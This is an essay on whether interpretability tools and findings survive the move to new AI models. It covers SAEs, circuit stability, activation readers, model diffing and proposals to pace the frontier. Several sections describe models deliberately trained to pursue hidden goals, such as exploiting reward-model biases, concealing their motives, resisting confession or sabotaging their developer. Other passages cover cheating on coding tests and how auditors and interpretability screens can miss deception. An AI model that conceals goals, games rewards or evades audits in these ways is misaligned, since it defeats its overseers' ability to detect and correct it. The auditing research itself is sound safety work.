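Some experimental models pass vectors instead of text tokens from one reasoning step to the next, and a vector can contain much more information than a token. If developers switch to such models, as Google DeepMind expects, they will lose the ability to read the model's reasoning, which is one of their most useful safety tools.

Resampling would also be difficult, because there would be no sentences to resample. If the model also stopped choosing at random between steps, every continuation from the same point would be identical until it began to write its answer. But removing the random choices would remove the main obstacle to calculating slopes, so attribution patching could, in principle, trace influence through the whole chain, although people would still have to work out what the vectors meant.

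Google DeepMind wants interpretability researchers to find a replacement for readable reasoning, such as a way to translate the vectors back into language. Activation readers are an obvious candidate, but people would have to trust the translations without an original text to check them against. Even on current models, where people can often check, interpretability methods sometimes produce convincing results that mean little.

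### SAE features from random weights

The usual check on an SAE's features is whether a language model's descriptions of them predict where they are active. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this check on networks that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced their weights with random numbers, trained SAEs on the activations, and scored 100 features from each SAE.

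The random version scored relatively poorly in the smallest model, but the gap between it and the trained version narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model their scores overlapped. A model can fail the test, though. Scores fell almost to chance when a trained model was given a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had the same vector twice.

The structure probably comes from the text. The word "serendipitous" is rare and means much the same thing whenever it appears. Even a random network preserves some trace of which word it received, so an SAE can find a "serendipitous" feature in a network that never learned the word. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks add structure of this kind, but did not establish which effect matters more.

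The SAE's features for the random network show nothing about what a model has learned, even though the SAE isn't exactly wrong about that network. So good scores on a new model are weak evidence that a rerun has worked, and may be even weaker evidence for larger models. Researchers can train a second SAE on a randomized copy of the model for comparison. They can also count how many different tokens each feature responds to. In the trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in the random models they mostly kept responding to only one or a few.

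Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and each of the four types of SAE tested was given exactly the right number of features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, found 43%.

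That is worrying for safety, since the features an auditor would most like to find, such as one for deceiving an overseer, are probably rare. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three types of SAE recovered almost none, although those three still explained about two thirds of the variance. Variance explained, the usual score, therefore gave little indication of how much the type of SAE mattered.

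They also trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and other real models, but forced each feature's direction to stay close to its random starting point. These constrained SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. On a test of whether researchers could edit one fact about something without disturbing others, the constrained SAEs scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

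This result is less damaging to SAEs than it sounds, because "close" allowed a lot of movement. Korznikov and colleagues required a cosine of at least 0.8 between a direction and its starting point. A direction that meets this condition can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a true feature, while two unrelated directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The constrained SAEs could therefore learn a great deal. When the team fixed the directions completely, the variance explained fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one type of SAE, and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. Ordinary training clearly adds something, but several of the standard scores are poor measures of how much. Korznikov and colleagues likewise present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs.

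### Circuits that change with the data

A circuit found in a new model might depend on the examples used to find it. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured this for EAP-IG, the version of attribution patching that averages slopes at several points. The study used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: choosing the right name, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a date range with a later year.

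Their main test was the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result depends on the sample. They built 100 new datasets by drawing examples at random from the original, allowing repeats, and searched for the circuit in each. The average Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their connections. Circuits from newly generated or paraphrased examples were more alike, with indices of about 0.79 and 0.80.

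The variation comes partly from the model and partly from the approximation. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 on each sentence of the name task, and found that a connection's effect typically varied from sentence to sentence by about half its average size. With the simplest form of attribution patching, which approximates these effects, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

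Changing the method's settings could make a much bigger difference. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two combinations of settings for the date task gave circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, for a Jaccard index of 0.086. The lowest index for the name task was 0.071, which corresponds to circuits of six and nine connections that shared one.

The second figure is less alarming than it looks because the name circuits in that comparison were too inaccurate to count as rival explanations of the full model's behaviour. All of them disagreed with it on at least 69% of examples. The date circuits are more troubling because six of the seven combinations of settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on only about 20% of examples, yet some of those circuits shared few connections. Makou and colleagues found that circuits with little overlap can do the same job,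 which may be what happened here.

Méloux and colleagues also found less stable circuits in the Llama models than in GPT-2, and concluded that reliable circuits are harder to find in more capable models. They compared only two model families, which differ in more than size, so this is a reasonable worry but not yet an established trend. They recommend that anyone who publishes a circuit also report how much it changes under resampling. This would be a useful check on reruns because attribution patching needs little computation, but it would not catch a method that makes the same mistake on every sample.

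### False details from activation readers

Anyone can check some of the claims an activation reader produces against the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) make false claims about that text at a substantial rate. Given a passage about Korean historical records, for example, an NLA named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved, so more training of the same kind may not fix this.

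They use several rules when reading the output:

- Pay more attention to themes than to details. Claims about the general subject of a text are true more often than names or quotations.
- Give more weight to a claim that recurs in the descriptions of several tokens.
- Check claims about the text against the text.
- Confirm anything important with another method.

They also deleted one claim at a time to see whether the reconstructed activation got worse. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

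These rules helped researchers diagnose why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions kept returning to a general idea, the foreign language, long before the model wrote any of it. This led researchers to the training data, which confirmed the idea. In the faulty examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

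Fraser-Taliente and colleagues derived the rules from claims about the input, but people most want to know what the model is thinking. An activation reader is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the target model never inferred. Repetition is less reassuring then, because the same reader describes every token and could repeat its mistake.

Researchers indirectly tested one kind of claim in the NLA descriptions, that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. The descriptions indicated this suspicion more often when the researchers steered the model towards that idea, and less often when they steered it away. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicated suspicion on 26% of problems from a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

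The NLA therefore seems to track something real, but the percentages are not the model's actual rates of suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read only 50 random tokens per response and counted the response if any of them showed suspicion. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, this method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the sample mostly missed the few sentences that expressed it.

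### Searching for a planted goal

Researchers can test whether a method detects hidden motives by training a model to have one, then asking people who haven't been told the motive to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2025, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later adapted the experiment. The hidden motive was to get high scores from *reward models*, which rate an AI's answers during training, by exploiting their mistakes.

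The developers trained the model in two stages. First, it read invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which claimed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some were harmless, such as liking recipes with chocolate, while others were dangerous, such as not wanting to tell people to see a doctor. Second, the developers trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal why. To succeed, an investigator had to find the motive behind the odd behaviours, not just the behaviours.

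*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) recounts that three of the four human teams found the hidden goal. People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so researchers began to use AI agents, which can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and that running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised this to 42%. Both figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents.

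The earlier successes depended heavily on the training data. Agents could search it for the invented documents or use an SAE trained on it, but they failed when the SAE was trained on other text. This is a serious limitation because a real hidden goal might not come from any identifiable set of documents.

NLAs did better in this respect. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found the goal 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one, even with other interpretability tools. The NLA had not been trained on the invented documents either, though it began as a copy of the model that had been trained on them. In a typical success, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found NLA descriptions that attributed this to known biases of reward models.

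Even so, most of these audits failed. If each audit independently had a 13% chance of success, at least one in a batch of ten would succeed about 75% of the time, but someone would still have to tell the correct report from the wrong ones. The 42% success rate of Anthropic's combined agents suggests that this is possible to some extent.

The NLA agents also had an advantage they would lack with a new model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias in the same model. The output of NLAs trained about two thirds of the way through the network mentioned some of the model's odd preferences but not the reward models behind them. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have to try several layers, and might pick one where the motive never appears.

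### Would a real goal be harder to find?

A method that finds planted goals may not find goals that arise by themselves during training. Sheshadri and colleagues provide the best evidence on how far such results generalize, because they planted the same 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. The behaviours included flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained half of the 56 resulting models on documents describing the behaviour and the other half on conversations demonstrating it. Within each half, each model then received either milder or stronger training against confessing.

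An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, but only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Whether tools that use the model's internals helped at all also depended on the training. The table shows how much they changed the agent's average success rate, compared with simply talking to the model:

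| Source of the behaviour | Milder training against confessing | Stronger training against confessing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | +6.7 percentage points | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Roughly no change | −3.8 |

Someone who had tested these tools only on the easiest models would have recommended them for the hardest ones, where they made the agent perform worse. This happened even though the underlying model and the behaviours stayed the same. A new model with a goal that nobody planted would be a much larger change.

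Agents can do worse with a tool than without it because they follow false leads. Steering models towards honesty, for example, often made them admit to misbehaviour they hadn't engaged in, and lowered the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. Agents also ignore good leads. SAEs found features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the agents asked the model general questions about puzzles and never looked for the cheating. A better agent might do better with the same tools, so a poor result doesn't necessarily mean that the information is missing.

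A real goal is probably harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model briefly on one behaviour changes a small, interpretable part of its activations, whereas a goal that develops over a whole training run might be more spread out. A goal planted through documents also comes with a verbal description. The model in Marks and colleagues' experiment had read the phrase "reward model biases", which probably made it easier for an NLA to name them. A model that learned to exploit its reward model by trial and error might have no such phrase for what it was doing.

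In some ways a planted goal could be harder to find than one that arises by accident, because developers train models with planted goals to resist the questions an auditor is likely to ask. An accidental goal might come with no such training, but a capable model might still learn to conceal it to preserve it, and those cases matter most.

Anthropic has also tested its full audit procedure on overt saboteurs. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and correctly cleared two harmless ones. The harmless models matter because a method that accused every model would also catch every saboteur. But two are too few to estimate how often the audit would raise a false alarm, and the three saboteurs had no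 training in concealment.

### Old findings as calibration

Existing findings can provide a different kind of check. Suppose researchers have good evidence that several older models plan their rhymes. If a new activation reader's output describes rhyme planning in the next model, and steering confirms it, the researchers have some reason to trust the tool's other outputs. This check is less artificial than a hidden-goal audit because nobody had to plant the behaviour.

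NLAs have passed a few checks like this. Their descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 plans its rhymes. Earlier work had located rhyme planning in a particular layer of Haiku 3.5, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on that layer. When they replaced the activation at the line break with one rebuilt from an edited description, the model consistently rhymed with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, where only the gentler method of adding a steering vector had any effect. In the hidden-goal model, the NLA didn't mention reward models at later layers, which agreed with earlier work that had found no feature for them there.

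The weakness of this approach is that when a method fails to recover a known mechanism, the method may have stopped working or the mechanism may have changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider three explanations possible for the difference between Haiku and Opus. The NLA might be worse at reading Opus, it might read the wrong layer, or Opus might plan its rhymes in a more distributed way.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Say you start out 60% confident that a method works on a new model. If the method works and the old mechanism is still there, it finds the mechanism 90% of the time. If the method is broken or the mechanism has gone, it appears to find it 10% of the time anyway. Your confidence should then change as follows:

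| Chance that the mechanism is still there | Confidence in the method if it finds the mechanism | Confidence in the method if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 91% | 36% |
| 20% | 80% | 55% |

Failing to find a known mechanism in a new model is a serious warning about the method if you expected the mechanism to survive, but it barely changes your confidence in the method if you expected major reorganization. Calibration is therefore least useful for detecting broken methods when models have changed the most. Finding the mechanism is still fairly informative in either case, provided that false recoveries are rare.

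That last condition is easy to violate. Researchers who know what they are looking for may accept a weak resemblance, and a method that finds plausible features in random weights might "recover" a simple mechanism almost anywhere. Running the same search on a randomized copy of the model would help reveal such false matches.

Known answers also leak into training data, as the "rabbit" couplet may have done. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of Marks and colleagues' experiment, but later models may well have been trained on accounts of it.

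Known mechanisms also tend to be easy to find. Finding induction heads in a new model is a reasonable test of a circuit-discovery method, but it is weak evidence that the method would find a circuit for deceiving an overseer, because nobody has a well-established circuit of that kind to test it on. Planted goals are closer to what auditors want to find, and researchers can confirm they are present by checking the model's behaviour after training. If a method finds a goal planted in a copy of the new model but can't find an old mechanism there, the mechanism has probably changed. If it finds neither, it is more likely that the method has failed.

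## Dividing effort when the next model is unknown

Research groups have to set their budgets before they can measure how well a finding or a method will hold up in the next model. A rough calculation can at least show which of their guesses matter most.

### Fifty findings and one new model

Suppose a team has 50 findings about its current model and wants equally good knowledge of the next one. It can check each old finding and work out afresh the ones that no longer hold. Or it can ignore them and rerun a method that produces findings of the same kind. The expected costs are

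$$C_{\text{findings}}=N\,[\,t+(1-s)F\,]\qquad\qquad C_{\text{method}}=R+(1-m)B+Nv$$

The values below are inventions for illustration, not estimates. Costs are in researcher-days.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | Number of findings | 50 |
| $t$ | Checking whether one old finding still holds | 2 |
| $s$ | Chance that it does | varies |
| $F$ | Discovering one finding again | 40 |
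| $R$ | Rerunning the method, including any retraining | 200 |
| $m$ | Chance that the method still works | 0.8 |
| $B$ | Rebuilding the method if it doesn't | 1,000 |
| $v$ | Verifying one of its outputs | 6 |

The method requires a total effort of $200+0.2\times1{,}000+50\times6=700$. The findings require $100+2{,}000\,(1-s)$, where $s$ is the share that survive. This is 500 if 80% survive and 1,500 if only 30% do. The two options require the same effort at $s=0.7$.

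The share of findings that still hold in the next model depends heavily on how detailed they are, since the comparisons between existing models suggest that algorithms carry over better than the particular attention heads that implement them. A sensible team might therefore keep its general findings and rerun a method on the new model to find the details.

The time each check takes also matters. Two days is plausible for a finding that comes with a repeatable test, but many findings don't. If each check took ten days, maintaining the findings would take 900 days even at 80% survival, and the method would take less time. Researchers who want a finding to last can help by publishing a test that others can run on another model.

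### When one reorganization breaks both

So far we have assumed that the method has an 80% chance of working regardless of how many findings fail. This overstates the value of methods, because whatever makes the old findings obsolete may also break the tools.

| | Findings | Method | Saving from using the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reorganization ($s=0.8$, $m=0.8$) | 500 | 700 | −200 |
| Reorganization affects only the findings ($s=0.3$, $m=0.8$) | 1,500 | 700 | 800 |
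| Reorganization affects both ($s=0.3$, $m=0.2$) | 1,500 | 1,300 | 200 |

The method is still better in the last row, but its advantage is three quarters smaller. Anyone who has to commit in advance also needs to guess how likely a reorganization is. The method is the better choice if that chance is above 20% when a reorganization would affect only the findings, or above 50% when it would affect both the findings and the method.

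This result assumes that rediscovering a finding still takes 40 days. Researchers need tools to rediscover findings, so a reorganization that breaks methods could slow that work too. At 60 days per finding, the findings would take 2,200 days and the method's advantage would be 900 days, slightly more than when the method was unaffected. The case for methods weakens only if people working by hand can handle the new model better than the method can.

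A team that has both old findings and a rerunnable method could spend 20 researcher-days checking ten of the findings before choosing between them. It would maintain the rest if at least six hold and rerun the method if fewer do. If findings survive or fail independently, this rule makes the right choice at least 95% of the time in the first and last rows of the table. If those two rows are equally likely, the expected effort is about 920 researcher-days, compared with 1,000 for committing to either the findings or the method at the start. The saving is modest, and the team must already have done the work to produce both.

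The better choice also depends on the size of each update. Suppose the developer releases two smaller updates instead of one large one, and each finding, like the method, has an 89% chance of surviving each update. The chance of surviving both is still about 80%. The total is about 620 if the team maintains the findings through both updates, but about 1,210 if it runs the method twice, because it has to repeat the run and verify all 50 outputs each time. Checking existing findings is therefore the better choice when releases are small and frequent, while rerunning the method is better when they are large and rare.

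### Errors nobody notices

The most serious problem with these formulas is that they omit undetected error. They add something for a broken method only when the team rebuilds it. If the method breaks and nobody notices, the total is still 200 for the rerun plus 300 for verification, the same as if the method had worked.

To include this, let $u$ be the chance that a broken method escapes notice, and $L$ the eventual cost of relying on it:

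$$C_{\text{method}}=R+(1-m)\big[(1-u)B+uL\big]+Nv$$

If a quarter of failures escape notice and each unnoticed failure loses the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-days, the method's total rises from 700 to 1,150 researcher-days when $m=0.8$, and from 1,300 to 3,100 when $m=0.2$. For a safety audit, 10,000 may be far too low. When losses are this large, the best use of money is probably better verification, even if it raises $v$ considerably. Doubling $v$ to 12 adds 300 researcher-days, which is worthwhile at $m=0.2$ if it cuts the share of failures that go undetected from 25% to 20%.

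Old findings carry a similar risk, because a check can pass when it shouldn't, but a method's mistakes are more likely to occur together. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an automated system can repeat a systematic error in every feature it analyses, whereas human investigators are somewhat independent of each other. Fifty findings that different people established in different ways are less likely to all be wrong for one reason than fifty outputs from one method. This is a reason to keep some of those findings even when using the method takes less effort.

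The formulas also leave out abilities that the old model lacked. A method might reveal these, but maintaining 50 old findings gives no information about them. The formulas treat the required effort as fixed, although interpretability agents should make rediscovery and verification easier over time.

### Interpreting only what changed

Model diffing is a compromise between maintaining everything and starting again. Researchers keep what they know about the old model and study only the differences in the new one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares this to how programmers review the changes between two versions of a program instead of rereading all the code.

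The clearest success is for models that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained a little further, on one narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tests whether someone can tell what the subject was without seeing the training data. The procedure is simple:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
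2. At the middle layer, subtract the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over all passages for each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{x}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big),\qquad j=1,\dots,5$$

3. Convert each average difference into the words it most resembles, and also steer the fine-tuned model with it.
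4. Give the words and the steered answers to an AI agent, which can also question both models, and ask it what the fine-tuning was for.

The study covers 33 models fine-tuned from seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. One model had been trained only on number sequences that gave it a preference for cats. Steering turned its joke about a barista and a quantum physicist into something about "cozy cat coffee", and an agent identified the preference. Agents with the activation differences were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

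The agent's answers were sometimes incomplete. Another model had learned false facts about baking cakes. The agent concluded that the model had been trained on technical culinary instruction, with an emphasis on scientific terminology, and scored 3 out of 5.

The main reason for caution is that the study used narrowly fine-tuned models. Each model's training examples had something in common, and the model apparently overfitted to it so strongly that a trace showed up even in unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, so the researchers warn against using such models as stand-ins for models with broader training. A new generation of a commercial model learns from far more varied data, so its differences from the last one will probably be much harder to read.

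### Would it work between separately trained models?

The subtraction makes sense because the fine-tuned model started as a copy of the original, so a given direction still means roughly the same thing in both. This isn't true of separately trained models.

A *crosscoder* gets around this by learning one dictionary of features for both models, with separate weights to translate each model's activations into the dictionary and back. The ordinary version tends to find features that the models share, because a shared feature helps to rebuild both sets of activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary into shared features, $S$, and features reserved for each model, $A$ and $B$:

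$$\hat x^{A}=\sum_{i\in S\cup A} f_i\,d_i^{A},\qquad \hat x^{B}=\sum_{i\in S\cup B} f_i\,d_i^{B}$$

Here $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, and $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are its directions in the two models. They trained this on 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text, far fewer than the billions used to train each SAE in Gemma Scope.

Researchers comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to discuss Tiananmen Square, but steering with this feature made it produce propaganda in one direction and a more truthful answer in the other. In Llama, they found a feature for American exceptionalism. When they compared two other models, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright feature is better evidence for the method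 because the researchers had not known about that difference beforehand, whereas earlier work had led them to look for the political ones.

So diffing separately trained models can turn up real leads, but it is far from listing what changed. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. When they repeated the training from three random starting points, the Communist Party feature appeared every time, but the American exceptionalism feature appeared only twice. A feature that exists only in Qwen also doesn't mean that Llama lacks the concept, since Llama may represent it differently.

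This last problem also affects related models. According to Barez and colleagues, fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. A reorganized model could therefore produce a long list of features that seem new, many of them old features in a new form.

The crosscoder offered a way to reuse a trained tool. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a vector that makes Llama flatter its users, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the matching directions in Qwen. The new vector made Qwen flatter users in a very similar way. If this works between model generations, researchers might not have to rebuild every steering vector and probe from scratch. But Llama and Qwen are the same size and have similar ability, and nobody has yet shown such a transfer across a large jump in capability.

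Even where diffing works, looking at the internals may not be necessary. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by having a language model describe how their answers differ. This was about as accurate as a method that used SAE features, and it often gave more useful descriptions. Both methods detected that the newer version used tables more often, in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%. The language model described the change as presenting organized information in tables, while the SAE method described it as using certain punctuation characters. The SAE method did better on mathematical notation, which the language model picked up only indirectly. But comparing answers can't find differences between the models that don't appear in their answers.

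Google DeepMind thinks safety researchers could also use diffing to find out what a technique did to a model. This use is more promising than comparing whole generations, because the two models differ only in whether the technique was applied. Between generations, diffing saves effort only if most of the model stayed the same and somebody already understood that part, since a list of differences from a model nobody understood explains very little.

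### Finding an aligned model before the transition

In 2022, Krakovna and colleagues described a plan for getting through a sharp left turn. Developers would use interpretability to find a model with good goals before its capabilities jump, then rely mostly on the model to preserve those goals, so the interpretability tools wouldn't have to keep working after the jump.

The order in which the model develops matters. A model that understands it is in training while it has bad goals has a reason to pretend, so developers would test it repeatedly and respond as follows:

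- If it understands its situation but doesn't yet have goals, restart the search.
- If it has bad goals or shows early signs of deception, restart.
- If a jump in capabilities is coming and its goals aren't good, restart.
- If it has good goals but doesn't understand its situation, train it to do so.

An aligned model would then have a reason to protect its goals, for example by avoiding new ways of thinking that might change them. With better tools, developers might also be able to redirect a model towards good goals instead of restarting.

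With this approach, tools don't have to work after the transition, but they have to work very well just before it. Krakovna and colleagues admit that current interpretability methods are too low-level to identify complex goals. Restarting also favours deceptive models that the tools miss. Suppose 10% of candidate models have good goals and the rest are deceptive, and a tool clears every good model and catches 90% of the deceptive ones. Then 10% of all candidates are good and pass, and 9% are deceptive and pass, so the model that developers finally accept has a 47% chance of being deceptive.

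The plan has other weak points:

- The search may take so many restarts that developers aren't willing to pay for it.
- A model may be able to reflect on its goals only once its general planning ability has arrived, which would be too late. Krakovna and colleagues think some reflection will probably come earlier, since people can foresee that a trip to Las Vegas might turn them into gamblers without being good at planning in general.
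- A model might try to preserve its goals and fail, because it doesn't notice subtle changes or foresee their effects. People may be unable to tell.
- A model might preserve its goals perfectly and still become dangerous. One commenter argued that this is the main problem, because goals that led to good behaviour in a weak model may lead to something else in a strong one. One of the plan's proponents agreed that this is a significant challenge, but expected a sufficiently aligned model to ask people for feedback.

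Timing is also a practical difficulty. The last model before the transition will be newer than the models on which researchers developed their tools, and researchers may not know that it is the last. The plan makes it less important for tools to survive the one large jump, but they still have to keep working through all the smaller steps before it.

### Staying with the current frontier

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries hard to understand the most capable current models rather than predict what a fundamentally different AI would look like. It thinks this is a fairly robust strategy even if the paradigm changes, because researchers who work this way will adapt. Predicting which research will transfer seems hard to the team, so it prefers to follow the change as it happens.

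This means letting many old findings lapse. Instead of checking or rediscovering them, the team would ask new questions about the new model, and would keep mostly its know-how. Moving early also has advantages. The team thinks it is much easier to have a large impact on the interpretability of reasoning models than on SAEs, because fewer people have worked on reasoning models.

The strategy also includes work whose long-term benefit is unclear. Google DeepMind calls using interpretability to make current models safer a "diversifying bet". A group that keeps solving real safety problems will probably have done something valuable by the time much more powerful AI arrives, even if many of its current assumptions turn out to be wrong. The test is whether developers who aren't fans of interpretability choose to use the results.

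This is good advice for a group inside a company that builds such models, if change is gradual. It offers less protection against a sudden jump, because the new kind of model might already be dangerous when researchers first get to study it. It is also harder for outsiders to follow. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so most researchers elsewhere can't study its latest ones. They may have to rely on older or open models and hope the results carry over.

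### Two weeks or three months

A team that plans to adapt also needs time to do it. In September, Dario Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) a law that would bar a company from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A government agency could lengthen the wait. In the meantime, Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

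These waits are meant to stop AI from improving itself too quickly, and they don't oblige a company to examine the model's internals or to wait longer if it finds something worrying. Amodei separately proposes that the government should be able to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. Still, the waits are a useful measure of how much time there might be for a rerun.

Computing time probably isn't the obstacle to rerunning these methods. Published reruns on smaller models took roughly a day per SAE or activation reader, and a company can use more chips on a larger model. If an activation reader for a frontier model needed 20 times as much computation as the one for Gemma-3-27B, its reinforcement learning would still take only a day and a half on 320 chips instead of 16.

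People's time is tighter. In the invented example, a successful rerun with verification takes 500 researcher-days, and one that also requires rebuilding the method takes 1,500. If 20 people can divide the work perfectly:

| Wait | Working days | Researcher-days available | What the team can finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 | 200 | The rerun, with no verification |
| 60 days | About 43 | About 860 | The rerun and verification |
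| 90 days | About 64 | About 1,290 | The same, but not a rebuilt method |

With 50 people, the team could only just finish the rerun and verification in 14 days. Adding people helps much less with rebuilding a method, because somebody first has to work out why the old one failed. The shorter wait might be long enough to rerun a method that works on the new model, but neither wait is likely to be long enough to rebuild one that doesn't.

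Researchers can gain time by starting before training ends, as Anthropic does with its activation readers. But Barez and colleagues point out that an explanation that holds for one training snapshot may not apply to another, and that probes and SAEs get worse when moved between snapshots. A team that starts early should therefore set aside time to repeat its most important checks on the finished model.

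Anthropic's 14-day rule, as worded, would also let the company use the new model for safety research, including interpretability. That could save people a lot of time, but it means using an unvetted model to help vet itself. For well-defined tasks, Google DeepMind suggests using weaker models that people have more reason to trust.

Some outside testers have had even less time than 14 days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that the evaluation organization METR received OpenAI's o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release. METR was studying the model's behaviour, which requires no new tools for reading activations.

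Critics think the waits are too short, for reasons that go beyond interpretability. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates that if six more generations of models separate self-improving AI from a loss of control, six waits of 14 days total only 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is more positive about the idea but also wants longer waits. His group's model predicts that waits of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, compared with about two weeks for waits of 14 days.

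Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. The postponement may be more useful to people preparing interpretability tools, who get six extra weeks to test them on existing models. That is enough time to automate a check or fix a known fault in an activation reader, but not to develop a method for models that reason in vectors.
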